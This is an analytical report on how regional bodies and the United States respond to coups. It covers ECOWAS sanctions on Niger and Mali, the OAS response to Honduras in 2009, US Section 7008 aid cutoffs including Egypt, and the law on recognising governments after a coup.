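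Niger's capital spending in 2023 was 5.6 per cent of GDP, about half of what the IMF had projected before the coup, but the government protected spending on security, health, education and food. A former presidential adviser told DW that ordinary people had suffered, "not the military who hold power". In the payoff model, a freeze deters or dislodges officers only so far as it reduces the value of power to them and to the soldiers they depend on, and unfinished public works matter much less to them than the army payroll.

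ECOWAS's *Final Communique* (2024) ended nearly all the measures on 24 February. It records that Bazoum was still in detention and the junta had produced no transition plan. It also calls him the "former" president and promises dialogue with "the Government of Niger", whereas seven months earlier ECOWAS had recognised only Bazoum's official acts.

Omar Alieu Touray, the president of the ECOWAS Commission, said the decision to lift sanctions on Niger was purely humanitarian. The communiqué mentions Lent, Ramadan and an appeal from Yakubu Gowon, a founder of the bloc. But four weeks earlier, Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso had announced they were leaving ECOWAS, and JURIST's *ECOWAS lifts sanction on Niger to prevent its exit from the bloc* (2024) interprets the decision as an attempt to keep them in. The communiqué supports that interpretation, since its longest part describes what ECOWAS and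 the three countries would lose from the withdrawal.

### The Alliance of Sahel States and the exit

The three juntas founded the Alliance of Sahel States in September 2023, while ECOWAS was still threatening Niger, and promised to defend one another against attack. On 28 January 2024 they announced that they would leave ECOWAS, complaining that its sanctions were harsh and unfair, that it had given them too little help against jihadist insurgents and that foreign powers influenced it. They turned the alliance into a confederation in July 2024. Their exit from ECOWAS, whose treaty requires a year's notice, took effect on 29 January 2025.

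On paper, the three countries gave up their right to ECOWAS's free-trade area, common external tariff and rules on free movement and residence. ECOWAS warned that regional projects worth more than $500 million could stop, and that the three would lose its backing for posts at the United Nations. ECOWAS stood to lose too, because the three countries accounted for 17.4 per cent of its population, about 10 per cent of its output and 22.5 per cent of its development bank's portfolio.

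In practice the break was only partial. On the day of the exit, ECOWAS told its remaining members to keep admitting the three countries' citizens without visas and applying the old trade rules to their goods until further notice. The Sahel governments also kept their borders open to ECOWAS citizens, though in March 2025 they imposed a 0.5 per cent levy on imports from outside their alliance. In May 2025 the two sides opened talks in Bamako on a permanent arrangement.

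The three also stayed in the monetary union, which let them keep the CFA franc, the central bank and access to the regional bond market. Niger raised about 458 billion CFA francs there in April 2024, two months after the sanctions ended. The three remain exposed to ECOWAS's most effective sanctions even though they left the bloc, because the monetary union imposed its own sanctions alongside those of ECOWAS in both cases and could do so again. Another freeze would now be politically harder, however, because soldiers or former coup leaders have governed four of the union's eight members since the coup in Guinea-Bissau in November 2025, and they have little reason to set a precedent.

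### Did the sanctions backfire?

Many critics say the sanctions strengthened the juntas by rallying the public around them. Thousands of people demonstrated in Bamako on 14 January 2022, and supporters of Niger's junta filled a stadium in Niamey on the day the ultimatum expired. But both juntas encouraged these rallies, and a crowd in the capital cannot show whether support rose nationwide.

There is little polling evidence on whether the sanctions rallied support for the juntas. In the days after the coup in Niger, the data company Premise polled people there for *The Economist*, and more than seven in ten backed the junta. Most respondents lived in the capital, and the sample did not represent a largely rural country. A bigger problem is that the sanctions had barely begun, so the poll mostly measured support the officers already had, or perhaps anger at the threat of invasion. Only a survey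 that asked the same question before, during and after the sanctions could show a rallying effect.

There is some evidence against the claim that sanctions strengthened the juntas. If the embargo on Mali had simply strengthened Goïta, he would have had little reason in 2022 to bring the election forward. Niger's junta went to the ECOWAS court to get the sanctions lifted, which suggests that it saw them as a burden. But a junta can gain popularity from sanctions and still want them lifted, so neither fact disproves the claim.

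Defenders of the sanctions reply that ECOWAS never tested them properly. It eased them in Mali before the junta had kept its promise, and lifted most of them in Niger after seven months without winning any concessions. Neighbours that refused to take part kept trade routes open throughout. Mali's experience partly supports this argument, because the junta made its only real concession while its accounts were frozen and abandoned it after they were unfrozen.

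The argument is weaker for Niger. Stricter enforcement would have required Mali and Burkina Faso to close their borders to an ally, and they had good reason to refuse. A longer embargo would also have harmed civilians. Within days, rights groups including the International Federation for Human Rights had asked ECOWAS to reconsider, in FIDH's *Niger* (2023), because civilians were suffering most. By early 2024 the World Food Programme expected 3.4 million people, 13 per cent of the population, to face acute food insecurity during that year's lean season, though conflict and drought also contributed.

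The sanctions backfired most clearly by giving the juntas a reason to leave ECOWAS. The juntas' stated motives are partly self-serving, since leaving also freed them from the bloc's election deadlines. Still, the threat to leave worked. ECOWAS could press a member only as long as that member valued belonging, and it gave way when three of them together said they did not. In March 2025 Tiani took the presidency of Niger for a renewable five-year term.

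### When ECOWAS uses force

ECOWAS's threat of force had been credible because of its intervention in The Gambia in 2017. President Yahya Jammeh lost the election of December 2016 to Adama Barrow and accepted the result, but later rejected it. ECOWAS mediators failed to persuade him to step down. On 19 January Barrow took the oath of office at the Gambian embassy in Senegal, and the UN Security Council expressed support for ECOWAS's efforts but preferred political means. Troops led by Senegal crossed the border the same day, then paused for a last round of talks. Jammeh flew into exile on 21 January.

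The Gambian case involved an incumbent refusing to leave office rather than a coup, and conditions were unusually favourable for intervention. Senegal surrounds The Gambia except on the coast. The Gambian army was small, and its chief had said that his men would not fight. The elected president was not in custody and was asking for help.

Niger offered none of these advantages. It covers more than a hundred times the area of The Gambia, and its army had long experience of fighting insurgents. The army command had sided with the coup within a day, and two neighbours had promised to fight on the junta's side if ECOWAS attacked. The junta was also holding Bazoum, and an attack to restore him to office might have led to his death.

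ECOWAS next had a chance to use force in Benin. On 7 December 2025 soldiers announced on state television that they had removed President Patrice Talon, but he was still free and most of the army stayed loyal. Within hours Nigeria sent fighter jets and troops at his government's request. ECOWAS ordered in standby force units from Nigeria, Ghana, Côte d'Ivoire and Sierra Leone, and the attempt collapsed that day. Beninese troops had already put down much of it, so it is hard to say whether the coup would have failed without foreign help.

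The difference between Niger and Benin fits the payoff model. In Niger, ECOWAS tried to make power worthless to officers who already had it. In Benin, its members acted while the outcome was still open, so a small force could change the coup's chance of success and hesitant officers could see which side would have air support. Eleven days before the Benin attempt, soldiers in Guinea-Bissau had taken power after detaining President Embaló, and ECOWAS suspended the country but sent no troops. A plotter comparing the three cases would conclude that he should capture the president before neighbouring countries can respond.

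## The Inter-American Democratic Charter and the 2009 Honduras coup

The governments of the Americas agreed on a common response to coups nine years before African governments did so at Lomé. They act through the Organization of American States (OAS), whose main penalty is suspension. Under its current rules, the OAS has suspended only Honduras, in July 2009, six days after the army flew President Manuel Zelaya into exile. No government recognised his replacement, and lenders and donors withheld several hundred million dollars, but Zelaya never returned to office.

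### Collective defence of democracy

The founding treaty of the OAS gives every state the right to choose its political system without outside interference. The collective defence of democracy is an exception, because members agree in advance that the overthrow of an elected government in one country concerns all of them. Lagos and Rudy's *In Defense of Democracy* describes this as a change in regional law that made the right to democracy, which citizens already had within their own countries, a collective right between countries as well.

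The OAS began with *AG/RES. 1080 (XXI-O/91)* (1991), usually known as Resolution 1080, which requires the secretary general to convene the Permanent Council, made up of the members' ambassadors, after any "sudden or irregular interruption" of democratic government. Foreign ministers or the General Assembly must then meet within ten days, but they are free to decide what to do. The OAS used the resolution in Haiti in 1991, Peru in 1992, Guatemala in 1993 and Paraguay in 1996. In Peru and Guatemala, it was responding to elected presidents who had tried to shut down the legislature.

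The *Protocol of Washington*, which OAS members signed in December 1992 and which came into force in 1997, added a penalty to the organization's founding treaty. Members can suspend a state whose "democratically constituted government has been overthrown by force" if diplomacy has failed and two-thirds of member states agree. Because the rule requires force, it does not cover a president who rules by decree or a legislature that removes a president by a dubious vote.

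The OAS General Assembly filled part of that gap in Lima on 11 September 2001, when it adopted the *Inter-American Democratic Charter* (2001), which drops the Protocol's reference to force. The Charter is a resolution rather than a treaty, so it needed no ratification but is less clearly binding than the Protocol.

### Interruption and alteration

Articles 17 and 18 of the Charter deal with prevention. Under Article 17, a government that believes its democratic institutions are at risk can ask the OAS for help. Under Article 18, the secretary general or the Permanent Council can arrange a visit to a country in difficulty, but only with its government's consent. That condition makes sense when soldiers are threatening a president, but it also lets a president who is himself threatening democratic institutions block a visit.

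Article 19 names two offences, an "unconstitutional interruption of the democratic order" and an "unconstitutional alteration of the constitutional regime that seriously impairs the democratic order". The Charter defines neither. On the natural reading, an interruption breaks the continuity of constitutional government, as when officers depose a president, while an alteration leaves the government in office but changes the constitutional system, as when a president takes control of the courts. Under Article 19, either one is an "insurmountable obstacle" to a government's participation in the OAS for as long as it lasts.

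The two offences lead to different procedures. After an alteration, Article 20 allows any member state or the secretary general to call the Permanent Council, which can try diplomacy and then convene a special session of the General Assembly. Article 21 provides for suspension only when that session finds that there has been an interruption and that diplomacy has failed. Suspension requires the votes of two-thirds of all member states, so an abstention or absence has the same effect as a vote against. Lifting a suspension under Article 22 requires the same majority.

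Article 19 bars a government from participating if it has committed an unconstitutional alteration, but the Charter does not expressly provide for a vote to exclude it.

### The removal of Zelaya

Zelaya, a wealthy landowner elected in 2005, had moved to the left in office and allied himself with Hugo Chávez of Venezuela. He planned a non-binding poll for 28 June 2009 on whether the November elections should include an extra ballot on calling an assembly to write a new constitution. The courts ruled the poll unconstitutional. The army refused to help with it, and Zelaya dismissed the army's chief. The Supreme Court then ordered Zelaya to reinstate him.

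Shortly before voting was due to start, soldiers arrested Zelaya and flew him to Costa Rica. Congress accepted a resignation letter that he called a forgery, voted to remove him and replaced him with the president of Congress, Roberto Micheletti, who was next in line. Micheletti called this a constitutional succession. His supporters could cite the court rulings, a vote that Congress said 122 of its 128 members had backed, and an arrest warrant that the Supreme Court said it had issued in secret two days earlier.

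The Congressional Research Service's *Honduran Political Crisis, June 2009-January 2010* sets out serious weaknesses in the legal defence. The Honduran constitution forbids expelling citizens, yet the army sent Zelaya abroad, which also stopped the judicial process before any trial. Some Honduran lawyers argued that only the courts could remove a president, so Congress had no vacancy to fill. The Supreme Court treated Zelaya as out of office, but when Micheletti left power it had still not ruled directly on Congress's actions. The resignation letter also undermines the claim of lawful removal, because Congress would hardly have needed one if it had been sure it could dismiss him.

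Even if the warrant for President Manuel Zelaya was genuine, it authorised his arrest and trial, but the soldiers neither detained him lawfully nor brought him to trial. His removal therefore fits Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup, although the civilian institutions approved it and civilians governed afterwards.

### Suspension and the withdrawal of money

On 1 July the OAS gave Honduras three days to restore Zelaya. On 4 July its members voted unanimously to suspend the country under Article 21, the first suspension since Cuba's in 1962. Latin American and European governments withdrew their ambassadors. Individual governments and lenders took the economic measures, because the OAS has no power to impose sanctions.

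| Lender or donor | Measure | Size |
|---|---|---|
| International financial institutions | Withheld loans and other transfers | About $485 million |
| European Union | Suspended budget support | About $93 million |
| United States | Ended economic and military aid | $32.7 million |
| Venezuela | Stopped oil deliveries | Half of Honduras's petroleum imports in 2008 |
| Some Central American neighbours | Blocked trade | 48 hours |

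The American cut consisted of $10.3 million in security assistance, $11.4 million for development programmes run by the Honduran government and $11 million for two transport projects. The United States still gave Honduras about $42.5 million that year for purposes such as education and disease prevention, so more American aid continued than stopped. A US statute requires the government to end some aid after a military coup. The State Department held that the coup was not a *military* one, but it still ended the aid that the statute would have covered. It also revoked the visas of Micheletti's officials and supporters.

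Micheletti and Congress cut central government spending by 10 per cent and the budgets of decentralised agencies by 20 per cent. The economy shrank by an estimated 4.4 per cent in 2009, but the global financial crisis and the American recession had already reduced exports, tax revenue and remittances. The budget cuts are better evidence of the penalties' effect than the fall in output, because the loss of foreign support directly caused the cuts.

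### Mediation and the November election

President Óscar Arias of Costa Rica mediated. His plan of 22 July, the San José Accord, would have returned Zelaya to the presidency at the head of a unity government, with an amnesty for both sides and a promise not to pursue constitutional reform. Zelaya accepted it and Micheletti's side rejected it.

The United States then used the coming election as leverage. On 3 September the State Department said it could not support the outcome of the November vote under existing conditions. Later that month Zelaya secretly returned to Honduras and took refuge in the Brazilian embassy, and Micheletti responded by suspending civil liberties and shutting down two leading opposition broadcasters. Senior American officials flew to Honduras on 28 October, and two days later Micheletti and Zelaya signed a new accord. It promised foreign recognition and an end to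 sanctions, but left Zelaya's return to a vote in Congress. The accord set a date for submitting the question to Congress but apparently no deadline for the vote.

The accord was failing within days. Micheletti named a unity government with himself at its head, and Congress put off the vote on restoring Zelaya. American officials nevertheless announced that they would support the election whatever happened to the accord. GAO's *Review of U.S. Response to the Honduran Political Crisis of 2009* (2011), an audit for Congress, records that the United States had come to seek international acceptance of the election as well as a negotiated end to the crisis. Once US support for the election no longer depended on the accord, Honduran legislators had little reason to bring Zelaya back.

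Porfirio Lobo of the opposition National Party won the presidential election on 29 November with 56.6 per cent of the vote. Three days later, 111 of the 128 members of Congress voted against restoring Zelaya. Lobo's defenders noted that the parties had chosen their candidates, and the electoral tribunal had taken office, before the coup. His critics replied that nobody could campaign fairly under curfews and media closures. The OAS, the European Union and the Carter Center, an American organisation that monitors elections, had cancelled their observer missions.

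The United States, Colombia, Costa Rica, Panama and Peru accepted the election result, but Brazil, Argentina and Venezuela did not. Lobo took office on 27 January 2010, and Zelaya left the embassy for the Dominican Republic the same day. In May 2011 Colombia and Venezuela brokered an agreement that let Zelaya come home without facing prosecution. The OAS readmitted Honduras on 1 June 2011, sixteen months after Micheletti's government ended, with only Ecuador opposed.

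### Why condemnation did not restore Zelaya

Micheletti's government had to survive only until an election already on the calendar. It would hold out as long as

m × c < L

where m is the number of months for which it expected to bear the penalties, c is their monthly cost to the people in charge and L is what those people would lose if Zelaya returned. On the day of the coup, the election was five months away and the inauguration seven. When the two sides signed the October accord, the figures were one and three. A penalty of constant size therefore put less pressure on the government every month, and foreign governments would have had to keep increasing it just to maintain the pressure.

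Zelaya's opponents had also gained most of what they wanted on the first day, when they removed him and stopped the poll. Micheletti was not a candidate in November, so a shorter or poorer period in power mattered less to him than it would have to an officer planning to rule for ten years. Prolonging the penalties could have changed the calculation only if outsiders had convinced Hondurans that they would treat the next government as they treated Micheletti's. The October accord suggests that this threat had some force, since Micheletti signed only after the Americans had put recognition of the election in doubt. But the threat might not have been enough to restore Zelaya, and carrying it out would have meant punishing a president who had not led the coup.

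Domestic support mattered too. The legislature, the courts, the Catholic hierarchy, business associations and Zelaya's own party had opposed his poll, whereas almost every organised group in Burkina Faso rejected the 2015 coup. But Micheletti was not especially popular. In an October opinion poll, 42 per cent of Hondurans recognised Zelaya as president and 36 per cent recognised Micheletti. Micheletti depended more on institutions than on public opinion, and the penalties did not divide those institutions.

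### Venezuela in 2002 and Paraguay in 2012

The Charter's first test had come in Venezuela, seven months after its adoption. Officers detained President Chávez on 12 April 2002 and announced that he had resigned. Pedro Carmona, a business leader, took the presidency and dissolved the legislature and the Supreme Court. These events look like an interruption of the constitutional order on any reading, but the Permanent Council condemned an "alteration" and used Article 20 to call a special session of the General Assembly for 18 April. Loyal troops and large crowds had brought Chávez back by 14 April, so the members never had to consider suspension. His quick return is little evidence of the Charter's power, but the Council's response shows that governments can choose the milder label even when soldiers are holding the president.

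The dispute over Paraguay was about how much procedure a lawful removal requires. In June 2012 its Congress impeached President Fernando Lugo for poor performance of his duties, a ground the constitution allows. The lower house voted 76 to 1 to charge him, and the next day the Senate removed him by 39 votes to 4, after giving his lawyers about two hours to defend him. Mercosur and Unasur, two South American blocs, suspended Paraguay. The OAS secretary general visited and advised against suspension, and the OAS did not suspend the country.

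Congress used its own constitutional power and the army seized no one, so the case for calling this a coup is weaker than in Honduras. But a trial that leaves no time for a defence can serve the same purpose as a forged resignation. The Charter sets no minimum procedural standard for distinguishing a harsh impeachment from an unlawful one.

### Elected presidents who dismantle checks

Critics say that the OAS acts against coups but seldom against elected presidents who weaken courts, legislatures and electoral bodies. The Charter's text supports this criticism, because suspension requires an interruption of the democratic order, and so does the OAS's record. When Nicaragua allowed President Daniel Ortega to run for another term in 2011 despite a constitutional ban, neither the secretary general nor any member state invoked Article 20. Ratzlaff (2026), in *25 años defendiendo la democracia*,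 sees containing such erosion of democracy as the challenge the Charter now faces.

Defenders can reply that the Charter expressly covers alterations and that members have used that provision. In April 2017 the Permanent Council found an unconstitutional alteration in Venezuela, where the Supreme Court had taken over the legislature's powers. Members also have principled reasons to be cautious, because each step in a gradual takeover may be lawful by itself, and many Latin American governments remember foreign interventions carried out in democracy's name. *Why a Shield for Democracy in the Americas is Under Strain*, from the New York policy organisation AS/COA, still describes the Charter as a worthy bulwark against authoritarianism.

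The OAS can criticize an elected president, but it has struggled to go further. A 2018 resolution that opened the way to suspending Venezuela won 19 votes, but suspension would have needed 24. A government that expects suspension can also leave the organization, as Nicaragua did in 2023 after giving notice in November 2021.

### Nicaragua in 2026

On 19 July 2026 Ortega declared that Nicaragua would hold no more elections. In September the National Assembly gave first approval to constitutional changes that would abolish them, according to Infobae's *Grupo de expertos de la ONU alerta que la rendición de cuentas* (2026). Other accounts describe the reform more narrowly, as a ban on candidates whom the government considers traitors.

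Even this announcement did not produce immediate agreement in the OAS. Diario Libre's *La OEA aprueba reunión de cancilleres para abordar la crisis política* (2026) reports that a proposal to convene foreign ministers failed to win the necessary 18 votes on 5 August. It passed two weeks later by 29 votes to 1. Brazil voted against it because it thought the meeting premature, and Mexico abstained because it feared turning a political and human rights problem into one of regional security. *Organization of American States approves meeting of foreign ministers on Nicaragua crisis* (De Andres, 2026) reports that the Council called the meeting under Articles 61 to 63 of the founding treaty. The OAS could no longer suspend Nicaragua, since Article 21 of the Democratic Charter applies only to member states.

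The ministers met on 2 October and adopted a resolution by consensus. It called for free elections and the release of political prisoners, and created a group of volunteer states to seek talks with the government and its opponents. Caracol Radio's *OEA crea grupo para buscar diálogo con Nicaragua ante crisis democrática* (2026) reported that those present considered Nicaragua still bound by the Democratic Charter, and that Brazil and Uruguay objected to describing Nicaragua's conduct as a possible danger to regional peace. Ten countries joined the group, including Brazil and the United States, and had 60 days to recommend diplomatic and legal measures. The resolution ruled out force.

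The United States had already imposed its own sanctions on Ortega, his wife and co-president Rosario Murillo, and much of their government. Infobae's *Nicaragua no da señales de diálogo a dos días del plazo fijado* (30 November 2026) reported that analysts saw little prospect of talks before the group's 2 December deadline and that neither side had announced any contact.

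## Aid cutoffs under United States law and their exceptions

Section 7008 of the annual US foreign aid funding law, the statute at issue in Honduras, requires the United States to stop certain aid to a government after a military coup, whatever regional organisations decide. Officials applied it to Myanmar within a day and to Niger after eleven weeks. They never decided whether it applied to Egypt, where far more military aid was at stake.

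### What the law forbids

The rule dates from the 1980s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Coup-Related Restrictions in U.S. Foreign Aid Appropriations* (2025). Congress first barred aid to El Salvador if a military coup deposed its elected president, and a year later it extended the bar to every country, according to an older edition of that report. After the Honduran coup, Congress changed the provision's title from "military coups" to "coups d'état". In 2012 it extended the provision to coups in which the military plays a decisive role, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank.

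The law that the U.S. Congress adopted for fiscal year 2026 bars direct assistance to a government after a military coup or decree deposes a "duly elected head of government". It also covers a coup or decree "in which the military plays a decisive role". The law does not define "duly elected". As worded, it does not apply when one junta overthrows another, as in Burkina Faso in September 2022, or when a president outstays his term.

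The bar covers bilateral economic aid, security assistance, multilateral assistance, and export and investment support. Several kinds of aid can continue:

- aid that does not go to the government, such as grants to charities;
- aid for elections, public participation in democratic processes or a democratic transition;
- aid that Congress has authorised "notwithstanding" other laws, including humanitarian relief, some health programmes, education and counternarcotics work;
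- aid that the president considers necessary for national security, once he has notified Congress.

The Congressional Research Service finds that, in practice, Section 7008 mainly suspends military aid that the State Department administers. The section does not mention the Defense Department's budget, but applying it usually also stops that department's main programme for training and equipping foreign forces, because a separate statute forbids the department to give aid that another law prohibits. Because the army loses training and equipment, the penalty is better aimed at officers than the ECOWAS freezes on Mali and Niger were.

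Aid to the government can resume once the secretary of state certifies that a democratically elected government has taken office. Unlike the African Union's Charter, the law does not bar coup leaders from standing for election. Thailand's coup leader, Prayuth Chan-ocha, stayed on as prime minister after the 2019 elections, and Gabon's coup leader won the presidency in 2025. The United States lifted the restriction in both cases.

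Congress added a waiver for the 2023 fiscal year. The secretary of state can now exempt individual programmes after consulting other agencies and the committees that control the money, and certifying that the exemption serves national security. The State Department first used the waiver in 2024, to give Gabon maritime security aid.

### Deciding whether a coup has happened

State Department officials, advised by the department's lawyers, examine the facts and decide whether soldiers have deposed a duly elected government, according to Lawfare's *The Complexities of Calling a Coup a Coup*. Lawfare also points out that the facts trigger the law, whether or not anyone uses the word "coup". But the law sets no deadline for the decision and gives nobody outside the executive branch a part in it, so an administration can keep aid flowing by not reaching a conclusion.

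Administrations have also interpreted the conditions narrowly. After the 2010 coup in Niger, the State Department noted that the president had extended his own rule, implying he was no longer duly elected. American officials called the fall of Burkina Faso's president in 2014 a popular uprising, although commanders had pressed him to leave office. In Honduras, and in Niger in 2010, the United States still suspended aid as if the law applied, which left officials free to restart programmes without certifying that an elected government was in place.

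The sums in the table are those that American officials announced at the time.

| Coup | Determination | Delay | Aid affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, July 2013 | None | No decision | $260 million in cash and several weapons deliveries, held without a determination |
| Thailand, May 2014 | Coup | Days | About $4.7 million |
| Zimbabwe, November 2017 | None | No decision | Other laws already barred the aid |
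| Myanmar, February 2021 | Coup | 1 day | $42.4 million redirected away from the government |
| Chad, April 2021 | None | No decision | None |
| Burkina Faso, January 2022 | Coup | 25 days | Nearly $160 million |
| Niger, July 2023 | Coup | 76 days | Over $500 million |
| Gabon, August 2023 | Coup | 54 days | Small |

A simple explanation is that officials decide quickly when a cutoff does little harm to American interests. Most American aid to Myanmar already bypassed its government, and freezing about $1 billion of government funds held in the United States was a harsher measure than the aid cutoff. Niger had American drone bases in Niamey and Agadez, and Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, puts American military assistance to the country at more than $500 million. Washington also hoped that delay would encourage the officers to reinstate President Bazoum. *The United States Designates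 the Overthrow of Niger's Government a Coup d'État* notes that senior officials condemned the seizure of power on the first day without calling it a coup.

Two cases fit this explanation less well. Thailand is a treaty ally, yet the determination took only days, perhaps because so little money was involved. Gabon received little American aid, yet the determination took almost eight weeks. The cases are too few and too different for the table to show how much strategic interest matters.

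### Egypt, 2013 to 2015

Events in Egypt closely matched the terms of Section 7008. Voters had elected Mohamed Morsi in 2012, and on 3 July 2013 the army detained him, suspended the constitution and installed an interim president. Huge crowds had demanded his departure, but the law makes no exception for coups with popular support.

Egypt received about $1.3 billion a year in American military aid. In return, the United States benefited from Egypt's peace treaty with Israel, permission for American military flights and fast passage for American warships through the Suez Canal. A cutoff would also have caused trouble with American arms manufacturers, because Egypt could order weapons against aid that Congress had not yet approved.

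In late July the administration told members of Congress that it would not decide whether a coup had taken place. The State Department said that the law did not require a formal determination and that making one was not in the national interest. The text of the law does not require a determination, but the ban on aid does not depend on one either, so critics could reasonably say that the administration had made a mandatory rule optional.

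The administration still withheld some aid. In July it delayed the delivery of four F-16 fighter jets. After security forces killed hundreds of protesters in Cairo on 14 August, President Obama cancelled a joint military exercise. On 9 October the administration suspended deliveries of F-16s, Apache helicopters, Harpoon missiles and tank kits, along with $260 million in cash for the government, until it saw credible progress towards an elected civilian government. Training, spare parts and help with counterterrorism and border security continued.

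Congress then removed the legal problem. From the 2014 fiscal year, it made funds for Egypt available with conditions but "notwithstanding" other laws. Deliveries resumed in stages:

- In April 2014 the administration agreed to send ten Apaches for use against insurgents in Sinai, and they arrived late that year.
- In June 2014, the month General Sisi became president, it released about $575 million in military aid.
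- On 31 March 2015 Obama lifted the hold on twelve F-16s, twenty Harpoon missiles and up to 125 tank kits.
- The first of these jets reached Egypt in July 2015, two years after the coup.

The administration justified the 2015 release on national security grounds and did not claim that Egypt had met the democratic conditions. The partial hold had not made Egypt's rulers share power, and Gulf monarchies had pledged far more money than the United States withheld.

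Strict use of Section 7008 might not have delayed the jets any longer. The secretary of state could have certified Sisi's election in 2014, as a later secretary certified Thailand's, and ended the cutoff nine months before Obama released the weapons. A strict cutoff would have mattered more in the first year, when it would have stopped nearly all the military aid. It would also have shown officers elsewhere that an important ally could lose its aid after a coup.

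### The argument over discretion

Critics of selective enforcement worry about its effect on those officers. In the payoff model, a penalty deters less when plotters doubt it will be imposed, and an officer who remembers how the United States treated Egypt has reason to doubt it. Selective enforcement would therefore weaken deterrence most in countries where the United States has bases or other interests to protect.

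In a debate on the news site Semafor (Elimian 2026, *Debatable*), Alexander Noyes of the Brookings Institution argues that dropping democratic conditions encourages military takeovers and that the United States should punish coups quickly and consistently. He supports talking to juntas but would make a return to civilian rule a condition of security assistance.

Supporters of flexibility say that a rigid rule makes the United States give up influence just when it needs it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* says that once a new ruler is secure, the choice is between pressing for a transition and keeping American access. In Elimian's debate, J. Peter Pham, a former American envoy to the Sahel, blames the Biden administration's approach for Mali's turn to Russian mercenaries and the loss of the two bases in Niger.

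The Niger case gives Pham's argument limited support. The administration waited 76 days before it applied the law and kept American troops in the country afterwards. The junta ended the military agreement only in March 2024, five months after the determination, and the troops left by that September. France has no equivalent of Section 7008, yet its troops had to leave Niger even sooner. This suggests that the law was not the main reason Western forces lost their bases, but it does not show that the law was harmless, because France had also taken a harder line against the junta.

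Some critics object to the breadth of the penalty rather than to officials' reluctance to apply it. According to the Wilson Center, an American research institute, they argue that the restrictions may harm the long-term interests of a country's citizens and its region.

The waiver addresses part of each side's argument. Officials can now find that a coup has happened and still exempt a programme they consider vital, so they have less reason to avoid the finding. After Congress created the waiver, the administration determined that coups had occurred in Niger and Gabon, though both determinations took weeks. Frequent waivers would weaken the penalty, but plotters could still expect the United States to acknowledge that a coup had taken place.

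The European Union also has discretion, but it can suspend aid without first deciding whether a statute applies. Under the Cotonou Agreement, its former partnership treaty with African, Caribbean and Pacific states, a serious breach of democratic principles led to consultations of up to 120 days, and then to "appropriate measures", with suspension as a last resort. The EU could act at once in urgent cases, and the Samoa Agreement, which replaced Cotonou, keeps a similar procedure. The EU stopped budget support and security cooperation with Niger three days after the 2023 coup. It had allocated €503 million to the country for 2021 to 2024. Its response to Egypt was much milder. In August 2013, foreign ministers agreed to suspend export licences for equipment that could be used for repression, but they did not cut off aid. Not needing a legal determination therefore let the EU act faster in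 Niger, but did not make it stricter with strategically important countries.

### The aid cuts since 2025

A threat to cut aid can deter a coup only if the aid would otherwise continue. In early 2025 the Trump administration paused foreign assistance worldwide, reportedly ended most democracy and human rights projects, and largely dismantled the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which had run much of the civilian aid. Governments lost programmes whether or not they had come to power in a coup. The Congressional Research Service's *Democracy and Human Rights Promotion in the Trump Administration's Foreign Policy* (2026) records that Congress also cancelled some funding it had already approved.

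The same problem affects humanitarian aid, which Section 7008 exempts. In March 2026 allAfrica published a letter from House Democrats opposing a reported plan to end lifesaving assistance to seven African countries. These included Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, which are ruled by juntas, but also Malawi, where voters had chosen a new president in 2025. If elected governments lose aid alongside juntas, officers have less reason to think that a coup will make a difference to their country's aid.

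Military aid has held up better. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs* (2026) lists $8.88 billion for security assistance in the 2026 fiscal year, down from $8.93 billion the year before. The largest part is $6.16 billion to help foreign armies buy American weapons, and Israel and Egypt usually receive about three-quarters of that. Most countries at risk of a coup therefore have little of this money to lose. The administration asked to cut total funding for foreign operations by about 30 per cent in 2027, but the House voted for a cut of less than 3 per cent. In its *National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs Appropriations Act, 2027*, the House Appropriations Committee promises to maintain robust funding for Egypt.

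American policy has also become friendlier to governments that took power in coups. By March 2026 the administration had lifted sanctions on Malian junta officials. Nick Checker, head of the State Department's Africa bureau, told Elimian that normalising relations with the Sahel's rulers did not endorse how they took power, and that lecturing them about democracy was ineffective. In August, allAfrica's *Madagascar* (2026) reported closer military cooperation between the United States and Colonel Randrianirina's government. Such cooperation does not necessarily break Section 7008, since joint exercises and visits need not involve aid to the government. But it gives officers another reason to doubt that the United States will treat a coup as disqualifying.

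Section 7008 remains in force. A temporary funding law extends the 2026 rules until 11 December 2026, and the House's bill for 2027, *H.R. 8595*, repeats the ban. In September 2025 the ban applied to Burkina Faso, Guinea, Mali, Myanmar, Niger and Sudan, although Congress had exempted some aid to Myanmar and Sudan.

Other laws can stop aid where Section 7008 does not. According to The Rio Times' *US Bars Non-Humanitarian Aid to Sudan* (2026), a presidential memorandum of 20 November bars most non-humanitarian aid to five governments for the 2027 fiscal year because they have done too little against human trafficking. The five include Chad, which the United States never penalised under Section 7008 after generals took power there in 2021.

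## Recognition and what a government that seized power gains from it

The United States can cut off aid to a junta under Section 7008 and still deal with it as the country's government, as it did with Thailand's after the 2014 coup. Refusing to recognise a junta goes further, because it denies the junta's authority to act for the country, whether by drawing on its bank accounts, suing in its name or appointing its ambassadors.

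### States, governments and ambassadors

Governments recognise a state when they accept that a country is a legal person that can own property, sign treaties and owe money. A coup does not change this status: Myanmar remained a state after the coup of February 2021, and its treaties and debts continued. A coup does put in doubt who may act for the state, and other governments settle that by recognising a government or declining to. The question rarely comes up after an ordinary election.

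Governments can also recognise one another without having diplomatic relations, or have contact without recognition. The United States broke off relations with Iran in 1980 but does not dispute who governs there. India works with the Taliban authorities in Afghanistan without formally recognising them, according to IANS's *Taliban admin yet to gain global recognition, except from Russia* (2026). Lawyers traditionally inferred recognition when one government accepted another's ambassador, but the inference depends on what the host intended. China's president accepted a Taliban ambassador's credentials in January 2024, but China has still not formally recognised the Taliban government.

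### Effective control and the Tinoco arbitration

Under the traditional test, the government is whoever has effective control of the country, however they gained it. The best-known case arose from a coup in Costa Rica, where Federico Tinoco, the secretary of war, overthrew President Alfredo González in January 1917 and ruled until August 1919. In 1920 the restored government annulled the contracts that Tinoco's government had made. Britain objected on behalf of two British companies, a bank that held 998,000 colones in Tinoco-era notes and an oil company with a concession to explore.

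The United Nations' text of *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims (Great Britain v. Costa Rica)* (1923) includes both sides' arguments. Costa Rica argued that Tinoco's contracts were void because he had ruled in breach of the constitution. It also argued that Britain had refused to recognise Tinoco, so it could not now claim rights from his government.

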